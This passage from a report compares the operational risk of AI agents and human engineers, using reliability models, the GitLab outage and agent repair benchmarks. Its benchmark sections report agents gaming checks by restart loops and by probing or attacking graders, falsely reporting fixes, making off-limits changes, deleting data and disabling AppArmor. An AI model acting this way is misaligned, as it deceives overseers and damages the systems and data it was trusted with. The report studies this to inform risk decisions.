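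The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is quicker. It has nine types of task, each with a base probability of failure, and a list of conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how much of it applies:

Error probability = base × [1 + (maximum multiplier − 1) × share that applies], with one bracket for each condition

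Suppose an engineer has to rebuild a broken database replica during an outage. *Human reliability analysis*, an HPOG briefing for the oil and gas industry, gives a base error probability of 0.16 for a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill. The maximum multipliers below come from *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016), and the shares are invented.

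| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Share that applies | Actual multiplier | Error probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.16 |
| Time pressure | 11 | 10% | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| Emotional stress | 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| 3 a.m. instead of 4 p.m. | 2.4 | 100% | 2.4 | 1.15 |

The formula gives the engineer a 48% chance of making an error in the afternoon. At 3 a.m. it gives 115%, which is impossible, so the analyst would have to cap it at 100% or reconsider the shares. Halving the share for time pressure lowers the afternoon result to 36%. With such a large base value, small differences in judgement change the result a lot.

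Even 48% is far higher than the FCA's 1.6%, and the two numbers measure different things. Most production changes are much easier than this task. HEART also estimates the chance of an error, and many errors do no harm. As Kelly and Boring point out, people correct some of their own mistakes, and colleagues or safety systems catch others. A company that used HEART's result as the probability of an outage in the risk formula would overstate the human baseline.

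The evidence behind the multipliers is uneven. Bell and Williams assessed about 25,000 papers and found only 180 with usable error data. They raised the maximum multiplier for stress from 1.3 to 2 based on a few studies, whose results ranged from 2% more errors to more than twice as many. None of the studies they describe involves people administering servers. Risktec's *Introduction to Human Reliability Assessment* says the field relies heavily on expert judgement partly because few people see why they should collect such data.

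HEART is probably more reliable for comparing conditions than for predicting how often engineers will fail. Its largest multiplier here would be 17, for someone unfamiliar with the task, and people are least reliable at around 3 a.m. If a company wants an agent only for night-time alerts, it should therefore compare the agent with what its engineers do at night. An average over all changes, most of them routine and made in office hours, would overstate how reliable the engineers are when responding to those alerts.

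### The GitLab deletion

An incident at GitLab on 31 January 2017 combined several of these conditions. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the company's code-hosting service had one main PostgreSQL server and one replica. Engineers had spent the evening dealing with a surge in database load, caused partly by spam and partly by a background job deleting an employee's account after a troll had reported it for abuse.

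Around 11 p.m., the replica fell so far behind that the main server had already removed log files the replica still needed. GitLab kept no archive of those files, so engineers had to rebuild the replica by hand. They emptied its data directory and started the copying program, which appeared to hang. It was waiting silently for the main server, which is normal, but GitLab's runbooks didn't mention this.

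After several failed attempts, an engineer suspected that leftover files were the problem and decided to empty the directory again, but he ran the command on the main server by mistake. He noticed within a second or two and stopped it, but only about 4.5 GB of around 300 GB remained, as GitLab (2017) reported the next day.

The backups failed as well. GitLab's daily backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error, and the receiving mail server had rejected the warning emails. Nobody had turned on disk snapshots for the database servers, because the team assumed the other backups were enough. Nobody was responsible for testing whether the backups worked.

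GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had made about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Without that copy, the company would have lost nearly 24 hours of data. Restoring it took around 18 hours because the disks were slow. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes to its database, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code itself was stored elsewhere and survived.

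The human baseline has to include accidents like the GitLab engineer's deletion on the wrong server, but we can't estimate their frequency from one case. We would need to know how many times engineers at GitLab and similar companies have emptied a database directory on the correct server, and nobody publishes that number. A company that estimated its baseline from a few quiet years would probably conclude that its human operators never destroy data, which would make any agent look worse than it should.

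GitLab decided to focus on recovery and on making it obvious which server an engineer is using, rather than on blocking dangerous commands. It reasoned that a safer delete command doesn't protect against a corrupted disk or the many other ways to lose data. The broken backups would have been just as harmful if a script or an AI agent had deleted the directory, so a company comparing agents with people should test its backups first and assume the same chance of recovery for both.

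## Tests of agents repairing live systems

In controlled tests, researchers set up a running application, inject a fault, ask an agent to repair it using tools that can inspect and change the system, and check the result once the agent stops. Unlike outage surveys, these tests therefore count attempts as well as failures.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems of this kind on Kubernetes, software that starts, restarts and connects programs across a group of machines. In one problem, a service in a small social network has the wrong network port, so simulated users' requests fail. The agent can read logs and performance data and run Kubernetes commands. It first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model marks against a checklist. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's marking agreed with a human expert's 95 times. The agent then tries to repair the system,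 and a program checks whether the fault is gone and requests succeed again.

A weak check can pass an agent that hasn't repaired anything. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier test, by restarting programs in a loop, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place. For each of its 20 tasks, *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) required that a scripted correct repair pass the check and that doing nothing fail it.

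### Finding the fault and choosing a repair

Clark and colleagues ran each problem three times with four combinations of agent and model. Stratus is built for operations work, while Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
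| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The noise consisted of short disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program crashing and restarting by itself. It made every agent worse at diagnosis, because they all tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found.

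Agents often repaired a system they had misdiagnosed. In tests without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a successful repair in 62% of the cases it misdiagnosed, and Codex with GPT-5.4 did in 35%. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom to a familiar fix or kept trying repairs. Stratus with Sonnet made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. Each extra attempt on a live system is another change that could do harm, and the success rate doesn't measure that risk.

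Agents also sometimes failed to repair problems they had diagnosed correctly. In tests without noise, this happened in 11% of correctly diagnosed cases for Stratus with Sonnet, 16% for Claude Code, 24% for Codex and 32% for Stratus with Kimi.

Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, found a much larger gap. They collected evidence from 302 incidents in Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop, and asked language models to use it to identify each fault and choose a repair from a fixed set of operations. The best results came from five models with a retrieval system that supplied relevant material. Even when these models had correctly identified the broken service and the kind of fault, GLM chose an invalid repair 39.5% of the time, DeepSeek 43.5%, Kimi 47.8%, Qwen 50.0% and MiniMax 62.0%.

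These figures probably overstate how often the models would fail to restore a service. All five models failed on all 96 incidents involving DNS, the system that translates service names into network addresses. These incidents account for 80% of GLM's invalid repairs, and it chose a valid repair for 88% of the other incidents. Qwen's plans for DNS faults often didn't name the dependency to repair, which alone made them invalid. Qi and colleagues also ran Qwen's plans on a live system, where all 146 valid ones worked. They didn't count a recovery if the plan was invalid, so we don't know how many of the other 156 plans would have restored the service.

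The models in this test also had only one try, whereas Clark and colleagues let their agents watch the result and correct themselves. Allowing corrections is more realistic for a restart, but the first choice may be the only one that matters for a deletion.

Qi and colleagues compared the models with ordinary automation by writing a fixed table that assigns one repair to each kind of fault. Given correct diagnoses, the table produced valid repairs for 59.9% of incidents, about as many as GLM and more than the other four models. A company with mostly similar incidents might gain little by letting a model choose the repair, even if the model is excellent at finding the fault.

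### A working service and a finished repair

An agent can get a service running again without finishing the job. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 18 combinations of agent and model 12 tasks, such as restoring power to a server, removing a crashed database node and setting up a storage cluster. Each combination had three attempts at each task, with full administrator rights and usually 30 minutes per attempt. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code had the highest average score, 89.2%, and completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenCode had the lowest average, 45.5%.

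The scores combine several kinds of check. Pooled over all 18 combinations, the results were:

| Kind of check | Question | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does the service work now? | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | Does the repair survive a restart? | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup | Are leftovers and old settings gone? | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The low figure for cleanup comes from only two tasks. One recreates an incident at a university computing centre. The agents usually restored access to the data but left behind a marker for an open incident. Only one of 54 cleanup checks passed, in an attempt by Grok 4.5 in Cursor CLI. In the other task, agents left behind installation files and outdated scheduler limits, and 188 of 432 checks passed.

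The durability failures matter more for operational risk than forgotten markers, which may waste an engineer's time but don't cause an outage. For example, an agent may correct a network setting in the running system without saving the change, so the fault comes back at the next restart. That could be weeks later, when nobody connects the fault with the repair.

Fu and colleagues used a stricter test of whether a repair was finished. They ran ten models on a chat service, a business application and an online shop, giving them narrow permissions and an hour for each task. An attempt counted as a success only if the finished repair passed two checks.

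- The outcome gate sends fresh traffic to the service for three minutes after the agent has stopped. It measures response times, errors and the share of successful requests, and compares them with limits taken from the healthy system.
- The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the repair still holds. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task permitted and that protected data is intact.

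GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting had the highest pass rate, which Fu and colleagues give as 64.3% in their abstract and as 60% and 65% elsewhere. Across all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 59% of attempts, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 44% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 26% for Muse Spark 1.3, which came last. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

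The agents would have scored much higher if only the outcome gate had counted. In 2,129 of the 3,000 attempts, the repair got the service running properly and so passed that gate. Nearly half of those repairs (990) failed the safety gate because they were temporary, went beyond what the task allowed or left something damaged.

The failures fall into five main classes. The counts overlap, because one attempt can fail in several ways.

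| Failure | Attempts | Details |
|---|---|---|
| The fault or its damage remained | 809 | The fault itself in 302; duplicate or inconsistent records in 507 |
| The repair did not last | 782 | It disappeared after a restart or when the fault's trigger recurred |
| The agent stopped too early | 756 | The service was still outside its limits under traffic |
| The agent changed something off-limits | 448 | Mostly settings in a different part of the system from the fault |
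| The agent never reported finishing | 317 | It ran out of time or steps |

These failures carry different risks. When an agent runs out of time, an hour is lost but an engineer can take over, whereas an agent that changes an unrelated setting may cause a second incident. In 51 attempts, agents altered protected settings of a PostgreSQL server. Removing their permission to change such settings would have prevented this, though the agents might still have failed to fix the original fault.

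The models also differed in how they failed. Fu and colleagues assigned each failure to a single class. Running out of time accounted for 32% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and off-limits changes for 9%, while for Grok 4.7, running out of time accounted for 7% and off-limits changes for 31%. Two agents with the same pass rate could therefore pose very different operational risks.

Agents made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of these still failed. About half of the failures were on the outcome gate alone. Some agents stopped while delayed work was still being processed, and others never cleaned up the records that the fault had corrupted. Most of the other failures were on a safety check, often because the agent kept changing settings. In 145 attempts, the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. Agents that made no further changes after the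 full fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for agents that made more changes. Some of the second group may have continued because they detected that something was still wrong.

An agent's report is weak evidence that a repair worked. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues had a hidden program break a database again about once a second, so no repair could last. One agent reported success in 11 of 17 attempts. Each time, it had tested the database with a single write, which happened to succeed before the next break. A company can easily avoid this mistake by having a program monitor the service for a while before anyone closes the incident.

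### Dangerous commands

Gao and colleagues also used a language model to search the agents' logs for risky commands. They report that it flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, but most of the 27 posed no danger to the system under repair.

| Flagged commands | Number | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Probing the test | 22 | Looked for grading files; one combination ran the grading script and another downloaded the published solution |
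| Destructive deletion | 3 | Deleted live data or wiped a node in Cassandra, a distributed database |
| Switching off protection | 2 | Disabled the Linux security system AppArmor across a seven-machine storage cluster to get around one faulty profile |

Gemini 3.6 Flash made two of the three deletions and Grok 4.5 made the other. Claude Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 each switched off AppArmor once. These five commands were one in 3,300, a low rate partly because agents issue many harmless commands in every task. Across the 515 attempts with logs, there was roughly one such command per hundred attempts, which matters if an agent handles hundreds of incidents a year.

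The true number of deletions was almost certainly higher than the three flagged. In one task, agents had to recover a SQLite database from its write-ahead log. Just opening the database can make SQLite clean up this log and discard the pages needed for the recovery. Of the 18 combinations, 13 made this mistake at least once. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max averaged a perfect score on this task, but 19 of the 22 probing commands also occurred there, so some of the scores may not be entirely earned.

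The SQLite case is a problem for companies that plan to start with agents that only investigate. Telling the agents not to change anything would not have helped, because they were already just inspecting the files. These companies would have to give the agent a copy of the files or deny it write access to the originals.

Counts by a language model also depend heavily on which model is used. When Fu and colleagues had four models check the same 2,272 attempts for signs of cheating, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. The question was different from the one in Gao and colleagues' audit, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat 27 as precise.

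Fu and colleagues describe a more serious case than probing for grading files. In an early version of their tasks, they forgot to include some of the requirements for submitting a solution. Claude Opus 5 didn't complete the task and instead attacked the grading program, getting it to run code that the agent had written. Production systems have no grader, but agents will meet impossible tasks there too, and could then attack a neighbouring program such as a payment service.

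### Vague instructions

The repair tests mostly give agents a clear goal, but engineers' requests are often less precise. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old code branch or rolling back a release. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action, how clearly they identify the target, and how far the consequences of a mistake would reach, while the system and the correct action stay the same.

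An agent oversteps if it acts on the wrong target or does more than the job requires. The agents ran without human approval, but they could stop and ask a question.

| Agent and model | Acted | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, when it acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83% | 46% | 56% | 2% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 33% | 68% | 32% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 32% | 56% | 11% |
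| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 28% | 58% | 38% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 27% | 56% | 45% |

According to the study's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but this range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The difference matters when a company estimates its risk, because an agent that stops to ask has done no damage. DeepSeek V4 crossed a boundary in the largest share of all runs, mainly because it almost never stopped to ask. In the runs where it acted, its rate was about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's.

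Vague instructions were by far the most harmful when the target was unclear. When the instruction named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were correct and stayed within bounds. When it used a phrase that could fit several objects, such as "the old one", that share fell to 8.6%, and agents acted on a wrong target 75.1% of the time. Vagueness about the action did less harm, lowering the share of safe results from 50.9% to 29.4%.

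The damage a mistake could do hardly affected how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained, low-impact setting and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production system where a mistake would spread and be irreversible. A careful engineer would be much more hesitant in the second case. If this result holds for other models, a company can't rely on an agent to be more cautious when a mistake would do more damage, and has to enforce that caution through permissions or approvals.

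This result may not hold for stronger models. Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, which are small, cheap models, and none of the leading models from the other studies. Vague requests also cause trouble for people. The GitLab engineer made the same wrong-target error in 2017, and Ji and colleagues based some of their tasks on that incident. But an engineer often knows from an earlier conversation which server "the old one" is, while the agents in this test had only the instruction and what they could find on the system.

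### From test results to operational risk

Comparisons within a single test are fairly reliable, because every agent starts from the same fault in the same system. They can show that agents often get a service running again without finishing the repair, or that it is more dangerous to leave the target of an action unclear than the action itself. A company can use such findings to decide what to check after each repair, starting with whether the service survives a restart and a few minutes of real traffic.

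Pass rates apply much less well outside the test that produced them. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code completed 72% of attempts perfectly in InfraBench and passed 36% in Incident-Arena. Since the agent and model were the same, most of the difference comes from the tasks and the strictness of the checks. Developers also choose tasks to challenge agents, rather than drawing them at random from real incidents. Fu and colleagues looked for problems that expose the weaknesses of leading models, and Gao and colleagues want strong agents to complete only about half of their next set of tasks.

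The mix of incidents in a test can greatly change an agent's success rate. On problems that Clark and colleagues took from earlier tests, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both the diagnosis and the repair right 63.7% of the time without noise. On new kinds of failure, such as disk faults and overloads that sustain themselves, its rate was 17.9%. Claude Code with the same model fell from 60.8% to 28.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 from 57.8% to 15.4%. When a disk returned occasional read errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application and never suggested examining the disk. Such faults may be rare in a given company, but they are probably overrepresented among its long outages.

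Results also become outdated quickly. In InfraBench, Claude Code's average score rose from 52.6% with Sonnet 4.6 to 77.2% with its successor, Sonnet 5. SREGym's figures for Sonnet 4.6 therefore probably understate how well the agents that a company would deploy in late 2026 would perform.

These failure rates aren't comparable with the FCA's 1.6% incident rate for production changes. A failed attempt in a test usually means that the agent didn't fully repair something already broken, not that it caused a new incident. The closest equivalents in the tests are off-limits changes and destructive commands, but the tests don't measure how severe these are. A forgotten marker and a wiped database node each count as a failed check, so the results can't replace the severity term in the risk calculation.

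The tests also leave out false alarms. Every system in InfraBench, Incident-Arena and SREGym needs work, so an agent that always intervenes is never wrong to do so. In production, an alert can clear by itself, and the best action may be to wait. Estimating the harm an agent does by intervening unnecessarily would require test runs on healthy systems.

None of the five studies had people attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. Engineers given an hour, narrow permissions and an unfamiliar chat service might also stop too early or forget to save a setting. Only tests that compare agents with human operators or with taking no action, such as DBA-Bench and SRE-Marathon, can begin to show whether an agent's failure rate is high or low for the job.

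## Tests that compare agents with human operators or with no action

Suppose 100 faults would each lead to 10 lost service-hours if nobody acted, or 1,000 in total. An agent repairs 60 of them, which cuts the loss to 2 hours each, but leaves 30 as they were and makes 10 worse. If those 10 lead to 40 lost hours each, the total is 820 hours, which is less than if nobody had acted. At 70 hours each, the total is 1,120, and the company would have lost less by doing nothing.

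The success rate is 60% either way, so it can't show whether the agent adds risk. That also depends on who else could have done the work. An engineer who repaired 90 of the faults, losing 4 hours on each, and left the other 10 alone would have lost only 460 hours.

A test of net risk therefore needs a second arm in which human operators handle the same faults or no one acts. DBA-Bench compares agents with human database administrators, and SRE-Marathon compares them with taking no action.

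### Agents and database administrators

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 106 faulty PostgreSQL databases with active workloads. An operator could inspect and change the running database over many steps, and had to find the cause of the fault among thousands of performance measurements, business logs and other activity. A run counted as a safe pass if the operator kept to the safety constraints and either the database measurably recovered or the fault was gone.

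Eight automated systems tried each scenario once. Six were general-purpose models and two were specialised database agents running on GPT-5.5. Together they diagnosed 32.7% of the faults, achieved the required outcome in 19.6% of runs and did so safely in 12.4%. The best system achieved the outcome safely in 19 of the 106 scenarios (17.9%), compared with 99 (93.4%) for the human administrators.

A failed run isn't necessarily harmful, so these figures support only a rough comparison of harm. In about 7% of the automated runs, the agent fixed the problem but broke a safety constraint. Some of the runs that fixed nothing probably broke one too. The administrators failed only 6.6% of scenarios for any reason, so the agents probably broke safety constraints at least as often as people did, and perhaps much more often. The figures don't measure how much damage this would do in production.

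Even a success rate of 17.9% could reduce downtime if failed attempts did no harm. Suppose a company lets the best agent work on each fault for 10 minutes, then calls an administrator if the fault remains. Over 100 faults, the agent's attempts take 1,000 minutes and spare the administrator about 18 repairs. Total downtime falls if an administrator needs more than 56 minutes per repair, including the time to get to a keyboard. Any damage from the failed attempts raises that threshold.

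The human result is a fair baseline only if the administrators worked under conditions similar to those of engineers on call. Someone who knows the test databases well and works on a quiet afternoon will do better than a generalist at 3 a.m. But the gap between the administrators and the agents is so large that poor conditions alone would be unlikely to close it. HEART's multiplier for working at 3 a.m. is 2.4, and applying it to the administrators' failure rate would still leave them with about 84% safe passes.

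The automated results are more likely to be out of date. In the repair test by Fu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37% of attempts, GPT-6 Sol 39% and the more expensive GPT-6 Astra 59%. Rerunning DBA-Bench with the best current models would probably narrow the gap with the administrators, but matching them would take a much bigger improvement than the one in Fu and colleagues' test.

*DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a newer database test, gave eight agents 454 problems, selected partly because an older agent had done badly on them. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24 out of 100, and most of the others scored below 45. The score depends mainly on how fast users' queries run after the repair and partly on the quality of a written report, so it isn't a pass rate. The test didn't include human administrators, so it can't show whether agents do better or worse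 than they would.

A human administrator commented on one of GPT-6 Astra's failed repairs. Other sessions were blocking users' transactions, and the agent kept terminating those sessions while a background program kept opening new ones. The administrator objected that terminating active sessions can disrupt work in progress, and that the agent should have coordinated with the people who owned the workload. The agent should also have traced the recurring updates to their source. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from being able to ask colleagues what a process is for, and a company could let an agent do this too.

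A human comparison group would be just as useful in tests that measure damage directly. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave six small models tasks with hidden hazards and counted how often protected data was permanently lost. With default permissions, this happened in 3.0% of trials for the safest model and 16.8% for the most harmful one. But in 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of one table. One of the tasks behind these losses told the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list left out the backup. Many people would have deleted it too. If human operators did so as often as the agents, those deletions would add nothing to net operational risk.

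Few studies of operations include a comparison group of human operators. *Automated Database Tuning vs. Human-Based Tuning in a Simulated Stressful Work Environment* (2025) compares people with an automated tuner, but tuning a database for speed is a different job from repairing one during an outage.

### Agents and no action

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two web shops and a train-booking system, all with simulated customers. They injected about sixty faults into each application over an hour, with around six active at a time and up to eleven at the peak. The mix of faults follows the causes that Ghosh and colleagues found in severe incidents at Microsoft Teams.

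Every two minutes, the agent gets up to 110 seconds to read the alerts and act. Nobody tells it when a fault begins, so it can also intervene when nothing is wrong. It can restart a service, roll it back, change its settings or repair its code. The test removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it.

Tian and colleagues compared ten methods, nine of which use a language model. They ran each of those nine with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth, Runbook, is ordinary automation that looks up each alert in a fixed table and then restarts the service, rolls it back or adds more copies.

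For each fault, a method earns a third of a point for linking the right alerts to an incident, another third for naming the cause, and the last third for repairing it. Attempting a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, halves the score for the whole run, but no method attempted one. Keep-agent, which combines fixed rules for grouping alerts with one model call per round, had the highest score, 41.3 out of 100 with Kimi K2.5. Runbook came second of the ten methods, with 33.5. Almost none of these points came from repairs. Runbook repaired the most faults, 2.4%.

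#### How the comparison works

The score leaves out what happened to customers, which Tian and colleagues measured separately as service degradation:

D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} q(t) dt

Here e(t) is the share of requests that fail at time t, ℓ(t) is the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and q(t) is the number of requests per second. D is therefore an estimate of how many requests failed or were slow. A request can both fail and be slow, so the formula caps the sum of the two shares at 1.

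The degradation level is D in a run with the agent divided by D in a run with the same application and faults but no agent. A level above 100% means customers would have been better off if nobody had acted.

In an example from the paper, customers send 10 requests per second. The share of degraded requests rises steadily from zero to 20% over one minute and falls back to zero over the next. The average share is 10%, so over 120 seconds D is 0.1 × 10 × 120 = 120 requests. If 240 requests would have failed or been slow without the agent, the agent's degradation level is 50%. An agent that left 300 degraded requests would have a level of 125%.

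Tian and colleagues also measured intervention risk, the share of an agent's actions that were out of bounds:

Intervention risk = (actions outside the affected services + forbidden attempts) / (all executed actions + forbidden attempts)

The affected services are those that the fault could reach through the application's dependencies. If an agent carries out ten actions, two of them outside these services, and also attempts one forbidden operation, its intervention risk is 3/11, or 27%.

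#### Results

Each figure is an average over the three applications.

| Method | Degradation level, Kimi K2.5 | Degradation level, GPT-5.6 Luna | Intervention risk, Kimi K2.5 | Intervention risk, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 86.9% | 100.8% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| RAG | 150.5% | 93.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| ORBIT | 92.8% | 98.6% | No actions | No actions |
| OpenSRE | 99.7% | 92.5% | 0% | 15.8% |
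| Keep-agent | 92.1% | 84.5% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Codex | 131.7% | 85.6% | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| Claude Code | 103.1% | 80.7% | 0% | 0% |
| OpsMem | 124.3% | 77.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| COCA | 132.3% | 87.6% | 5.1% | 10.3% |

Runbook, which uses no model, had a degradation level of 111.0% and an intervention risk of 2.8%.

Of the 18 combinations of method and model, 12 did better than no action and six did worse. The average level was 113% with Kimi K2.5 and 89% with GPT-5.6 Luna, so whether a method appeared harmful or helpful could depend on the model.

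Many of these differences may be noise. ORBIT never changed anything, so its level should have been 100%, but with Kimi K2.5 it was 92.8%. OpsMem with the same model made only five changes in three runs, and its level was 124.3%. Either those few changes did a lot of damage, or chance alone can shift the result by more than 20 points.

The improvements are also hard to explain. OpsMem with GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest level, 77.4%, but repaired no faults. It may have eased the symptoms without removing the cause, for example by restarting a malfunctioning service. However, OpsMem's result with Kimi K2.5 was at least as far from 100%.

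Repeated runs would help separate chance from real effects. Tian and colleagues tested ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on one of the web shops under three different fault schedules. Its intervention risk was 14%, 25% and 59%, and its overall score ranged from 7.3 to 20.1. They recorded the no-action run used for the degradation levels only once per release of the test. If that run was 10% milder than usual, the levels that depend on it would be about 11% too high.

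RAG's 150.5% with Kimi K2.5 is the strongest sign of harm. RAG and Keep-agent use the same prompt, evidence retrieval method and repair plan format, and they carried out 68 and 69 actions respectively. The main difference is that RAG lets the model group the alerts into incidents, while Keep-agent mostly does this with fixed rules. If the gap between RAG's 150.5% and Keep-agent's 92.1% is real, using a simple program to group alerts before the model sees them prevented a great deal of damage.

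RAG's results also show why intervention risk is a poor measure of harm. Only 1.5% of its actions fell outside the affected services, yet customers fared much worse than with no action. With the same model, ReAct had an intervention risk of 21.7%, but its degradation level was below 100%. An agent can stay within bounds and still do damage by restarting a service that was about to recover, or by rolling back the right service when the cause lies elsewhere. RAG took 47% of its actions on services with no active fault, but most of these counted as within bounds because another fault could have affected the same services. Permissions that enforced the same boundary would have stopped very few of RAG's actions.

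Runbook's level of 111.0% suggests that language models aren't the only systems that act too readily. Only four of its 179 actions were on services whose fault was later repaired. A company with automation like this should include the automation's failures in the human-only baseline. Measured against that baseline, replacing the automation with an agent might reduce risk even if the agent sometimes makes outages worse.

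#### Why production may differ

Doing nothing does less harm in SRE-Marathon than it usually would in production, because the test removes every fault within about twelve minutes. In one run, Keep-agent correctly rolled back a faulty service three minutes after the fault began. The service had recovered by minute 70, and the test would have removed the fault at minute 72, so the repair restored service to customers only about two minutes sooner. In production, a bad release can stay in place for hours if nobody notices it, and the same repair would then prevent a much longer disruption.

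The schedule is also much harder than normal work, as Tian and colleagues intended. When they gave ReAct only five faults and left each one in place until the end of the run, it repaired 50% of them, compared with 0.6% in the full test. These runs differed in other ways too, including how often the agent could act, so the improvement isn't due to the lighter load alone. But most companies don't have six simultaneous faults, and an agent that fails there may do well with one fault at a time.

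Both models were chosen to keep each run under $8, and neither was among the most capable available. Stronger models would probably repair more faults, but it is harder to predict whether they would also do less damage, because a more capable agent may act more often. Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Luna did relatively well at 80.7% without repairing any faults, so an agent's repair rate may not reflect its effect on customers.

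Service degradation also leaves out some of the worst outcomes. It counts failed and slow requests, so an agent that deleted a year of old orders would have little effect on it as long as the shop kept working. Companies would have to measure such losses separately.

For a company with engineers on call, no action is too easy a standard. Suppose an engineer would reduce degraded requests to 50% of the number expected with no action, and an agent would reduce them to 80%. The agent would look helpful compared with no action, but it would leave 60% more degraded requests than the engineer.

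## Failure rates of AI-written and human-written production changes

The best records comparing AI with people on real work cover code changes, not operational commands. Version-control systems store each code change with its author and date, and engineers usually leave a record when they undo one. Commands typed on a live server are rarely recorded as completely.

Some findings about code probably carry over to operations, such as the kinds of task that agents handle badly and how much the outcome depends on later checks, but the failure rates don't. A code change usually goes through tests and review before it reaches customers, and engineers can often restore the previous version, whereas a command takes effect at once and may delete something permanently. The comparisons of individual changes also count failures without measuring downtime or lost data, so they can inform the probabilities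 in the risk formula but not the severity.

### AI-generated C++ at Google

Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, tracked 3.52 million changes to Google's code between April 2025 and April 2026 and examined quality in about 350,000 changes written in C++. Google's tools record which characters came from AI as engineers work, so the researchers didn't have to guess a change's origin from its style.

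"AI-generated" here covers everything from autocomplete to agents that edit several files. The share of C++ changes written mostly by AI rose from 28% to 60% over the year.

| Outcome | AI-generated changes relative to human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Review threads that block a change until the author resolves them | 1.92 times as many |
| All review comments | 1.39 times as many |
| Time until the change is merged (accepted into the shared code) | 1.19 times as long |
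| Failed builds, in which the program doesn't assemble correctly | About 1.3 times as often |
| Errors that a checking tool detects while the program runs | About 1.3 times as often |
| Reverts | About 0.9 times as often |

Before the merge, AI-generated changes look worse on every measure in the table. After it, engineers reverted them slightly less often.

Review could explain why AI-generated changes fail more builds but are reverted less often. Suppose they start with 1.3 times as many serious faults as human-written changes, in line with the build failures. For them to have 0.9 times as many reverts, the share of faults that gets past tests and reviewers would have to be about 31% smaller than for human-written changes. That is plausible, given that reviewers raise nearly twice as many blocking objections to AI-generated changes. Tran and colleagues favour this explanation and conclude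 that existing checks catch the fatal errors.

The data don't rule out other explanations, because these ratios are unadjusted. The median AI-generated change was 89 lines long, compared with 33 for human-written changes, so the AI-generated changes probably drew fewer blocking threads per line. That makes it less certain that reviewers were especially strict. Large changes are harder to undo once other engineers have built on them, so a team may repair a fault with a new change and never record a revert. Engineers may also have used AI mainly for work that was unlikely to fail.

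Reverts also miss slower kinds of harm. Over the year, processor use by functions that AI had mostly written grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for mostly human-written functions, a difference of about 5%. For memory the difference was about 8%. The AI-generated code copied data more often and used Google's optimised shared libraries less. Such inefficiency wouldn't normally prompt a revert, but it can leave a service closer to running out of memory. Tran and colleagues found no clear link between the length of a review and whether inefficient code passed it, so reviewers may catch crashes more reliably than inefficiency.

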